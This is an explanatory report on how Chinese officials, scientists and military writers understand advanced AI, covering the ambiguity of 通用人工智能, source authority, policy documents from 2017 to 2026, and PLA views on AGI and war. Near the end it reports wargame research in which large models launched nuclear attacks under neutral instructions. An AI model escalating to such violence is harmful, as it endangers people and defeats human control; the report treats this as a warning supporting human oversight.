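# How Chinese researchers and policymakers conceive of advanced AI

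## Chinese terms for advanced AI and who uses them

China's central government made AI a national priority in 2017. Since then, Chinese officials, scientists, military writers and executives have written about AI systems that might match people at most mental work, far exceed them, act through robots, or build their own successors. Some foreign readers conclude from this writing that the state is racing to build human-level AI, while others conclude that it mostly wants useful software in factories, hospitals and offices. Much of the disagreement comes from reading different texts, and some comes from a single Chinese term that has two meanings.

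### The basic vocabulary

Chinese writers borrowed the terms weak AI (弱人工智能) and strong AI (强人工智能) from English. Weak AI does one kind of job, such as recognizing faces or playing Go, while strong AI would have something like human understanding or would act autonomously. The terms were already confusing in English. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that "weak" is an insulting name for systems that are very good at what they do, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" in discussing John Searle's separate question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Many Chinese writers now prefer to contrast specialized AI (专用人工智能), which works in one field, with general AI (通用人工智能), which works across many. Superintelligence (超级智能), or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability.

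A large model (大模型) is a very large neural network, a program that learns patterns from broad data such as text and images by adjusting billions of internal numbers, or parameters. Chatbots run on large models. A large-model ecosystem has grown around them, made up of computing centers, chips, data sets, open-source code, firms and applications, and this ecosystem receives most of the money.

Embodied AI (具身智能) learns and acts through a body, which may be a robot, a drone, a car or a simulated figure. Xiong Youjun, who manages a state-backed robotics innovation center, told the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2025) that embodied AI does physical work, while "disembodied" systems such as ChatGPT only talk. Many Chinese scientists also see embodiment as a way to reach more capable AI. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *具身智能发展趋势与展望* ("Embodied Intelligence: Development Trends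 and Prospects") that a system that keeps learning from its surroundings can escape the limits of models trained on fixed data. The Beijing municipal government's action plan for the field, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, calls embodied AI an important technical path to general AI. A speaker who praises embodied AI may therefore mean a robot industry, a route to general AI, or both.

A world model (世界模型) is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A robot with a good world model can simulate reaching for a cup before it moves. The technology-media company 至顶科技 (Zhiding Technology, 2025), in *通向AGI之路* ("The Road to AGI"), adds that such a model should capture physical cause and effect and guide decisions by simulating possible futures.

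Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which is then even better at building AI. An intelligence explosion (智能爆发) is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that might follow, though the Chinese phrase can also mean just a burst of intelligence. Chinese technical writing is full of milder expressions that a translator can easily mistake for these ideas. Zhang Yaqin (2024), in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), foresaw agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that would write code and upgrade themselves. That comes close to recursive self-improvement, but without runaway gains in capability. *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), the annual industry report of the government think tank CAICT, described models that "iterate autonomously" through contact with the real world. The mechanism it named was reinforcement learning (training by trial and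 reward), which does not involve an AI designing its successor.

### Where the term for general AI came from

Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in 2005, and Goertzel spread the term. He later learned that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. The term appealed partly because it echoed "general intelligence" in psychology, which IQ tests are supposed to measure.

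William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"). Goertzel came to prefer Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misread "GAI".

The word order of 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, creates an ambiguity that seems unintended. The term combines 通用 (general, or for general use), 人工 (artificial) and 智能 (intelligence), and the grammar doesn't mark which words belong together. Readers who take 人工智能 as a unit, the ordinary word for AI, get "AI for general use", as opposed to AI for one task. Readers who apply 通用 and 人工 separately to 智能 get an intelligence that is artificial and also general in the way human intelligence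 is. The English phrase encourages the second reading because it puts "general" right beside "intelligence".

Chinese scholars have noticed the ambiguity too. In *论通用人工智能之“通”* ("On the 'General' in General AI"), the philosopher Yan Hongxiu distinguishes "general" meaning "not confined to one field" from "general" meaning "similar to human intelligence", and draws different technical requirements from each. The first, looser sense is common in industry. China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had already entered a "general AI" stage, represented by large models, so it presumably did not mean human-level AI. CCID (2025), a research institute under China's industry ministry, used figures for the large-language-model market to describe the size of the "general AI industry".

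Hannas and Chang have leaned toward different readings of the term. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, concluded from hundreds of Chinese documents that it means more broadly capable AI, which might match, fall short of or exceed human intelligence. They welcomed the Chinese word order for not making human intelligence the standard. In the later interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang cited thousands of documents and said that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses, and that both countries have the same end goal. The parentheses are good evidence of how the term is translated but weaker evidence of aims, since a writer can put "AGI" after the Chinese words and still mean a chatbot that does many jobs. Many English speakers use "AGI" just as loosely.

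Liu Yongmou's *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The Complex Faces of General AI") found no consistent definition or measure of general AI among technical writers, and much exaggeration among promoters. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a commentary by a participant in talks between Chinese and Western experts, even people within a single company often share no definition, so an executive's remarks may be only a personal view. "General AI" is the safer English translation of 通用人工智能 because it doesn't commit to a particular definition. "AGI" is suitable when a speaker clearly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. What the central government means by the term is also disputed.

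### Whose words carry weight

A phrase used by the Politburo is very different evidence from the same phrase used by a start-up. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a Guardian story that reported a call to plan for taking Taiwan by force under a "state media says" headline. The call came from an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market subsidiary of the People's Daily. The guide explains that reporters on deadline tend to quote the most available source instead of the most authoritative one.

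The most authoritative texts are those that the leadership has approved collectively. Howard Wang's RAND study, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), lists Party Congress reports, Central Committee communiqués and five-year plans, all produced through long drafting and bargaining. A Party Congress report goes through several thousand suggested revisions in about a year. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) quotes the draft of the current five-year plan, the fifteenth (2026–2030), on exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence".

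The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, issues official summaries of its meetings, called readouts. Officials negotiate their wording, and outsiders read it closely. In April 2023, a Politburo readout promoted general AI for the first time. Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translated the readout's term as "general artificial intelligence". Two months later, The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translated it as "artificial general intelligence". An English reader who saw only one version would not have known that the term could be translated differently.

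Some readouts come from Politburo study sessions, where an outside expert gives a lecture and Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, adds remarks. CSET (2025) noted that the April 2025 session on AI was only the second on the subject, after one in October 2018. Preparation can take months, with as many as three dress rehearsals. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore reads the sessions mostly as a way to formalize and broadcast the leader's existing view, and seldom as a way to launch new policy.

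The State Council, China's cabinet, sits below the Party leadership and turns priorities into programs. It issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It later issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the founding document of AI+, the program to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The program's targets are for the adoption rate of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

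Ministries and local governments then write their own measures, which often repeat the national targets as well as the terms. The Chongqing municipal government's AI plan for the same five years, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), sets the same 90 percent target for 2030 and adds a local target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Local measures also show what a vague national phrase means in practice. Heide found that within weeks of the April 2023 readout, Beijing's city government published measures for general AI that offered large-model teams subsidized computing, better training data, and support for research on algorithms and safety.

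Articles in the Party press carry less authority than formal policy, and some carry more than others. Wang ranks People's Daily editorials first, then articles under the byline "commentator"; both express views that the Central Committee has approved. An article signed by an individual official or scholar carries less authority, even in the same newspaper. It shows what an influential person thinks, and may be one of several views in circulation. Advisers often write signed articles. The computer scientist Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, published *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* in the People's Daily in February 2025 to explain Xi's remarks on AI. Scientists and firms without an advisory role speak only for themselves, though they usually know far more than officials about what the technology can do.

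Articles like Gao's exist because the authoritative texts are terse. Party leaders announce decisions in fixed phrases called *tifa* (提法), which officials must repeat word for word to show that they have fallen into line, so any explanation has to appear elsewhere. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report*, even many Party members struggle to notice changes in wording, so Party-affiliated experts publish guides in the months after a major text. The state-run Economic Daily, for example, quoted the Politburo's sentence on general AI and defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition leaves the term ambiguous, because "universality" fits a general-purpose tool, while "autonomy" and "creativity" suggest something more like a person.

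Terms that top leaders make authoritative can also originate lower in the system. Wang traces Xi's slogan of a "world-class military" to air force theorists who had earlier written of a "world-class air force". The term "general AI" may have risen in a similar way. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* dates the first local general AI initiatives to 2020, three years before the Politburo took up the phrase.

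### The main institutions

Two Beijing institutes with similar names do different work. The Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) was founded by Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who returned from the United States in 2020, according to its brochure for the World Robot Conference, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) ("Toward General AI"). Zhu favors agents that learn step by step, as a child does. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) is a non-profit institute best known for large models. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, describes embodied AI as large models entering the physical world. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, builds large models and studies their safety. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, has long worked on AI inspired by the brain. Tsinghua University in Beijing trains many of the country's AI founders and employs several of the government's best-known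 advisers on AI.

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and developed an early family of large language models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models, and its research arm, DAMO Academy, said in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. Tencent and ByteDance build large models alongside their social-media businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are younger companies whose main business is their models.

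### Turning points, 2017–2026

- July 2017: the State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2018: the Politburo holds its first study session on AI.
- September 2020: Zhu Songchun returns to China to found BIGAI.
- June 2021: Alibaba's DAMO Academy announces a model with a trillion parameters.
- April 2023: the Politburo promotes general AI in a readout for the first time.
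- Early 2025: DeepSeek's new models win the attention of the top leadership.
- March 2025: the premier's annual Government Work Report includes embodied AI for the first time, according to Yicai's *China’s Gov’t Work Report Mentions ‘Embodied AI’, ‘6G’ for First Time* (2025).
- April 2025: the Politburo holds its second study session on AI.
- August 2025: the State Council sets targets for AI+.
- March 2026: the government rolls out the 15th Five-Year Plan, with its line on general AI.
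- July 2026: Chongqing issues its own five-year AI plan under the national one.

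## What central government documents say

The debate over whether the Chinese state wants AGI draws mostly on six central government documents. Three of them use the term general AI (通用人工智能): the State Council's 2017 plan, the Politburo readout of April 2023 and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The term does not appear in the accounts of the Politburo's two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, or in the August 2025 Opinions that set out AI+. The leadership has neither settled on the term nor dropped it. Each mention is very short, so its meaning depends a good deal on the context.

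### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan is mostly about industry and research capacity. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In DigiChina's translation, the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion by 2030.

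General AI is not among those goals, but it appears much further down, in a box of research topics. The box has eight entries on basic theory, from big data and swarms of cooperating machines to brain-inspired and quantum computing. The big data entry ends with the phrase that later readers focused on, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 (data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI). A research official would have read this as a topic on which to fund mathematicians, with no deadline or performance standard.

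The specialists who translated the plan for DigiChina within two weeks of its release rendered the phrase as "common AI data models and theories". The translation is loose, since 数学模型 means "mathematical models", but it suggests that experienced readers in 2017 saw no commitment to AGI in the phrase. Some later readers did see one. Their critics reply that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation and that the plan had no AGI goal. The critics are right about the goal under either translation, because the State Council named brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence as the areas for major breakthroughs for 2030 and did not include general AI.

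The plan includes ambitions to match or surpass people in particular abilities, though a search for 通用人工智能 alone will miss them. Under hybrid intelligence, which joins people and machines in one system, the State Council wanted learning and thinking that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Under machine perception, it wanted "superhuman sensing".

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become central to Chinese strategy. It quotes the 2017 phrase in Chinese as evidence that the Party's idea of frontier AI always included AGI. Later in the same article, it says that policy in 2017–2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能, but the phrase it quotes contains that term. Heide more accurately writes that the 2017 plan and its successors "rarely mention" general systems.

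Jamestown also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). Generalization, in the technical sense, is how well a system handles examples outside its training data. A face-recognition program that works in unfamiliar lighting generalizes well but is still specialized. The Chinese word for generalization, 泛化, also differs from 通用 ("general-purpose").

### The 2018 session and the 2023 readout

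At the Politburo's study session of October 31, 2018, Xi urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones" (无人区) and seek "disruptive breakthroughs" in theory, methods, tools and systems. He also called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He did not mention general AI. The Jamestown Foundation concedes this but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". But a call for disruptive breakthroughs would fit almost any research agenda, including one for better chips or machine vision. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic says that in the years around Xi's speech, Beijing favored facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

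The term "general AI" (通用人工智能) appeared in the readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy on April 28, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo called for taking the development of general AI seriously, building an innovation ecosystem and taking care to guard against risk (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). The surrounding passage, translated by Irene and Westgarth in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, deals with electric vehicles, charging stations, energy storage and upgrades to the power grid. In this context, general AI looks like another industry for the state to cultivate, though it is unclear what that industry would produce.

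Irene and Westgarth took the term to mean AGI and thought this was its first use in a statement attributed to Xi. They also found an older official use in a 2019 opinion article in the Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors, on how to assign criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". Because the article concerned criminal responsibility, the term presumably referred to something more independent than a chatbot. This stronger meaning was thus available in the official press well before the Politburo used the term.

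The closest thing to an official explanation of the 2023 sentence was an opinion article in the People's Daily, published a couple of months after the meeting. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the article cited the Politburo and then distinguished specialized AI, which does one task, from general-purpose AI (通用人工智能), which does several. The Skeptic says it barely discussed machines that could outthink people and described general-purpose AI as being in its "early stages".

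That is useful evidence for the weaker meaning, but an opinion article has less authority than an editorial. Large models were also already in wide use by mid-2023, so an author who described general AI as being in its early stages probably expected it to become much more capable than those models.

A June 2023 commentary in People's Daily was similarly practical. As The Star reported, the newspaper expected general AI to help with office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather science. It was concerned about intellectual property, privacy, online fraud and a lack of certain advanced chips. The writer probably did not expect human-level machines soon, since that would have raised more concerns.

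The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also had to decide what the Politburo wanted, and it treated general AI as one promising technology among several. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, it made general AI one focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The general AI projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, when the largest American clusters were heading for 100,000.

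In 2023, Heide reached a more qualified conclusion than either side in the later debate. Heide read the new documents as showing a clear shift toward the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. This is a claim about method, namely that the state had begun to back large models and the computing they need. It holds under either translation of the term, and Beijing's local measures that spring support it.

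### Two texts from 2025 without the term

The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a model that many observers considered close to the best American models. The headline of Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), calls for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications and orderly development. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and foundational software, and for closer ties between AI research and industry. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

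Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, noted that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence, generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents. The leaders obviously knew and cared about large language models, since regulators had by then written rules for generative AI and Xi had met DeepSeek's founder in person. That makes the omission of AGI harder to interpret, because it may reflect the same habit of writing in broad terms. Toner did see a sign of priorities in the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, whose field is computer vision. Toner concluded only that the leadership did not want to put the newer topics at the center, at least in front of an outside audience.

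Other contributors to the same DigiChina forum read the text differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States through AI adoption and has no need to race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the leadership's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms.

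A reader's interpretation can depend on which English translation they use. Xi's phrase 赢得优势 is "win superiority" in CSET's translation of Xinhua's report and "win the advantage" in the Jamestown Foundation's article. Both are fair translations, but "win superiority" sounds like a contest for dominance, while "win the advantage" could also describe business competition.

Four months later the State Council (2025) issued the AI+ Opinions, which call for AI to be broadly integrated into six fields by 2027: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth, and by 2035 China is to have fully entered a new stage of economic and social development based on AI. The numerical targets measure the uptake of AI devices and agents, not how capable the AI is. China could meet all of them with improved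 versions of its 2025 models, and building AGI would not be enough to meet them.

*The AI Plus initiative*, by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the absence of AGI and superintelligence from the Opinions a "glaring omission". It attributes the Opinions' priorities to demography. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and may shrink by 100 to 200 million by 2050. People over 60 make up about 22 percent of the population now and should make up 32.5 percent by 2035. With fewer workers, growth has to come from producing more with the same labor and capital. AI can help only if a very large number of firms start using it soon.

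The Jamestown Foundation reads the same Opinions as having "codified AGI-linked targets", because it counts scientific models, agents and AI-based companies as closely related to AGI. It similarly interprets an MIIT meeting in June 2025 as bringing AGI into national industrial strategy, but the terms it quotes from that meeting are 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用大模型 (industry-specific large models). Counting every use of a large model as a step toward AGI would remove the distinction between AGI policy and Chinese AI policy in general.

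The Opinions cover research as well as applications. The State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures, more efficient training and very large computing clusters. It also wants talented people to explore AI's "uncharted territories", which recalls Xi's language from 2018. A laboratory hoping to build AGI could seek support under several of these headings. Trivium China argues that the main national policies put the spread of AI first, but it does not deny that the state backs AGI research.

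Trivium China predicted that AGI might soon appear in a national policy because Chinese officials tend to follow global technology trends. Within a year of Mark Zuckerberg promoting the metaverse, local and national bodies in China issued metaverse policies that were actually about industrial uses of virtual reality. A central document mentioned general AI again about six months after the prediction.

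### The Five-Year Plan of 2026

The government submitted its draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan to the legislature on March 5, 2026. The draft mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Its only reference to general AI is the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore paths for developing general AI").

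These words appear in a section on improving models and algorithms. Just before them, the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle text, images and sound together), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型) to develop in step, with valuable practical uses driving their improvement.

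Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called the line the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan, also a major national policy document, contained the same six characters, 通用人工智能. The claim is therefore true only if the term meant AGI in 2026 and something else in 2017. That is possible, since talk of AGI became much more common in between, but it needs an argument. The state's request for routes to general AI is clearly new. In 2017 it asked for mathematical theory, and in 2023 the Politburo only told officials to take the subject seriously.

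The verb 探索 (explore) is mild for this plan, which uses 抢占制高点 (seize the commanding heights) for AI in industry. The plan is also cautious about very large computing clusters, for which it uses 论证建设 (roughly, study the case for building). Leaders convinced that enormous computing power would soon produce AGI would probably have used stronger language about both AGI and the clusters. Trivium China suggests that "exploring" reflects doubt that scaling up current systems is the only way forward, and reluctance to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The first explanation fits the neighboring list, which includes embodied AI and swarm intelligence, both possible alternatives to ever larger language models.

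Costigan pointed out in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the Government Work Report, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. The leadership seems to regard general AI as a research question for the next several years rather than something officials should deliver in 2026. Its inclusion in a five-year plan is still significant, because these plans have more authority than the AI+ Opinions.

### Translating the 2026 sentence both ways

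Hannas and Chang consider the dispute over the Chinese term closed, and in the interview with Kuo they advised readers not to get hung up on "psycholinguistic nuances". Yet CSET's own translators sometimes choose "general purpose AI". Published translations of the central texts vary just as much:

| Central text | Source of the English | English for 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | DigiChina | common AI |
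| 2017 plan | Jamestown Foundation | general artificial intelligence |
| 2023 readout | Heide | general artificial intelligence |
| 2023 readout | The Star | artificial general intelligence |
| 2026 plan | Xinhua | artificial general intelligence |
| 2026 plan | Trivium China | general artificial intelligence |
| 2026 plan | Costigan, in DigiChina | general-purpose AI |

Triolo was on the team that wrote "common AI" in 2017, and used "artificial general intelligence" when discussing the 2026 plan. Xinhua, the state news agency, also chose "artificial general intelligence", but that is the standard English equivalent, and a news translator would use it whatever the drafters meant. Costigan defends the other translation by arguing that 通用 describes the range of a tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with a human mind.

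The difference is easier to judge when each translation spells out its meaning. On the AGI reading, the passage runs:

> Encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and look for ways to develop AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Develop general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in step.

On the general-purpose reading, it runs:

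> Encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and look for ways to develop AI that serves many purposes. Develop general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in step.

General AI in this passage probably means something beyond the large models of 2026. General-purpose large models already serve many purposes, and the next sentence treats them as an existing product ready for practical use. Under the second version, the drafters would be asking researchers to look for a way to reach something that already exists.

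The AGI reading avoids that problem but has weaker support in the wording. Nothing in the passage compares AI with people. In the second sentence, 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", because the drafters pair it with 专用, "for a specific use". The AGI reading therefore requires 通用 to change meaning between the two sentences. Chinese readers can follow the change because 通用人工智能 is a fixed term. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab translates the passage this way in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, using "Artificial General Intelligence" in the first sentence and "general-purpose large models" in the second.

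A reading between the two fits best, in which the term means AI that is substantially more general than today's large models, without specifying how capable it is compared with people. AGI would qualify, and so would a system that could see, plan and handle objects in many settings but still fell well short of human ability. Hannas, Chang and colleagues gave the Chinese term a similar meaning in 2022.

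The test works only if someone wrote the two sentences to go together, which may not be the case. Many departments contribute to a five-year plan. MIIT had already paired general-purpose and industry-specific large models in June 2025, so industrial officials may have written the second sentence and people concerned with research the first. The overlap would then be weak evidence of what either group meant by general AI.

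### Whether the leadership is pursuing AGI

In ChinaTalk's debate, a government counts as "AGI-pilled" only if it believes that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive fields is likely within years, and that this justifies huge investment. ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic wins by this demanding standard, especially on government policy.

The Believer argues that the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI in 2023, because everyone was talking about it then, and cites Gao Wen, who wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The Skeptic answers that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "blindly follow trends" or join unrestrained international competition, and that regulators made Baidu wait months before offering its chatbot to the public. After DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the 2025 Government Work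 Report, the published report promoted AI+ and AI-enabled phones and computers.

The Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomatic rhetoric meant to calm the Americans. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes a panel, including the AI-policy scholar Gong Ke and executives from Tencent and Moonshot, that broadly agreed that China sees AI as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy and not as a race centered on AGI. That agreement is weak evidence on its own, because Chinese speakers have a reason to sound unthreatening abroad. But the State Council's AI+ Opinions have the same emphasis, and they are addressed to the provincial governments and ministries that have to carry them out. The State Council would have little reason to mislead the officials responsible for its own policy.

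The best opposing argument comes from the Jamestown Foundation, which holds that spreading AI through the economy and doing frontier research support each other, because applications bring revenue and political legitimacy while the research gives China control over the core technology. If so, a government that talks constantly about applications may also want AGI, and Loke's contrast between adoption and a race to AGI is too sharp. Jamestown treats AI+ as evidence of an interest in AGI, but its argument is only a good reason not to treat AI+ as evidence against one.

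ChinaTalk published its verdict before the AI+ Opinions and the Five-Year Plan were released. The Opinions strengthen the Skeptic's case. The plan's line on general AI somewhat strengthens the Believer's, because a top-level document now includes the goal of exploring paths toward it. That line still falls far short of ChinaTalk's standard, since officials can explore paths to general AI without expecting it within a few years.

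Qian suspects there is more ambition than the official language shows, and subtitles the article on self-improvement "Without looking like it". It opens with a December 2025 remark by the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who was relieved that China did not seem very "AGI-pilled", followed by the plan's sentence on general AI. *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, also by Qian, shows that use of the term "AGI" is not always evidence of a national race. For example, an "AGI Bar" has opened in Shanghai, jokingly billed as "all about bubbles". Qian advises asking what a speaker means by "AGI" and who they mean by "China".

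The central leadership wants researchers to pursue AI that is more general than today's large models. But its published documents give no sign that it expects human-level AI within a few years, or that it has organized national policy around building it first.

Published documents are a good guide to what the leadership wants officials and companies to do, but not to what leaders privately expect, and they would not mention a secret program. Trivium China thinks it highly likely that China is pursuing frontier AI research for military purposes, which would not appear in a State Council directive on factories and hospitals. Geopolitechs also finds official Chinese statements on AGI more cautious than the American debate, so a change in how China uses its resources would be a better sign of a drive for AGI than an American-style declaration. ChinaTalk says it would reconsider if the government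 or major investors began to concentrate money and computing power on AGI while changing their public tone.

Central policy since March 2026 has continued to favor applications. In April the education ministry published a plan for AI in education, available in English as CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026). The plan cites the AI+ Opinions and the national education strategy as its basis in its opening sentence. Xi's 2026 remarks on human control of AI are more about its dangers than about how to make it more capable. AI+ thus had a detailed education plan within eight months, but the Five-Year Plan's line on general AI does not appear to have led to a central plan.

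## How strategists and military writers describe future AI

Central documents mention general AI in a few words and give no reasons. Advisers, professors and military officers write at greater length in signed articles, explaining how they expect advanced AI to affect power between states. Some describe it as giving a decisive advantage to whichever country builds it first. Others describe it as a story Americans tell to serve their own interests, or as an ordinary productive technology whose benefits depend on how widely a country uses it. Several writers combine these views.

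### Gao Wen on the move to strong AI

Gao Wen has briefed China's leadership and directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner on the US Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology. His February 2025 article in the People's Daily clearly states the view that AI is a prize countries compete for. He calls AI a "strategic high ground in great power competition" and expects the country that takes the lead to have more say in international affairs.

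According to Gao, large models have begun the shift from specialized to general AI, and the world is now moving from weak to strong AI. Gao predicts that strong AI will eventually disrupt the whole economy and that whoever breaks through first will control what happens next.

Gao does not define strong AI, give a date for it, or explain why reaching it first would bring lasting control. Gao also praises DeepSeek for releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and build on, and asks the state to support more of them. If the best models are open, rivals can catch up quickly, and being first brings less of an advantage.

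Gao also devotes very little of a long article to strong AI. He places China in the world's leading group but sees weaknesses in theory, computing power and talent. The remedies he asks for are mostly practical: Chinese-made chips, a national computing network, and more AI in cars, hospitals and cities. Even strong AI matters to Gao because it would serve "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth based on advanced technology. The prospect of a decisive breakthrough makes all these requests more urgent, and Gao, as head of a national AI laboratory, has an interest in that urgency.

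Some Chinese scholars reject the common idea that AI will advance smoothly from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. One is the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng (2025), who compares the real path to a rock that has cracked but not yet split in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"). One crack lies between a tool and an agent that acts for itself. If Yang is right, steady progress in large models does not show that strong AI comes next.

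### AGI and war

Chinese military writers call warfare built around AI "intelligentized" (智能化), and see it as the stage of warfare after the mechanized and information-based ones. Before ChatGPT, most of them expected it to change how armies fight but not the nature of war. The Japanese defense researcher Masafumi Iida (2020) wrote that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected commanders and machines to make decisions together, and unmanned weapons to do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front to direct campaigns (*人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, "The Military Impact of AI as Seen by the PLA").

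In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), the Beijing scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) described the AI of the time as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They expected it to make drones cheaper, speed up decisions and let forces fight in loose networks that are hard to destroy. They also thought it would strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers and leave nuclear deterrence intact.

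Rong and Hu (2025), two officers at the PLA's National Defense University, rejected the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. Their essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared in the army newspaper PLA Daily in January 2025, with an editor's note defining AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in English, which their English translator takes as a sign that they do not mean general-purpose software. Later they use the term more loosely, calling large language models a representative form of AGI.

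Rong and Hu expect AGI to react faster and know more than any person, but they think its greatest effect will come from speeding up science and technology. Swarms of autonomous weapons would be strong in attack and hard to defend against, so each side would do best by striking first and would have reason to fear a surprise attack. Better intelligence should reduce the miscalculations that start wars, but it could also make leaders overconfident. AGI weapons would also spread more easily than nuclear ones, and some countries would probably use them before they were ready.

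Rong and Hu see a dilemma in using AGI weapons for deterrence. A threat deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the other side to carry it out, so AGI weapons lose much of their deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire. But giving AGI that authority would let machines decide who lives and who dies. Rong and Hu cite wargame research in which large models launched nuclear attacks even when their instructions were neutral. They conclude that AI must remain under human control, though they also want the PLA to treat AGI as a priority and prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy using it.

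Much of this reasoning comes from abroad. Rong and Hu draw on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and the American wargame study. The essay shows that Chinese officers knew of the Western debate about AGI, but it gives no sign that the PLA had made its own assessment of when AGI might arrive.

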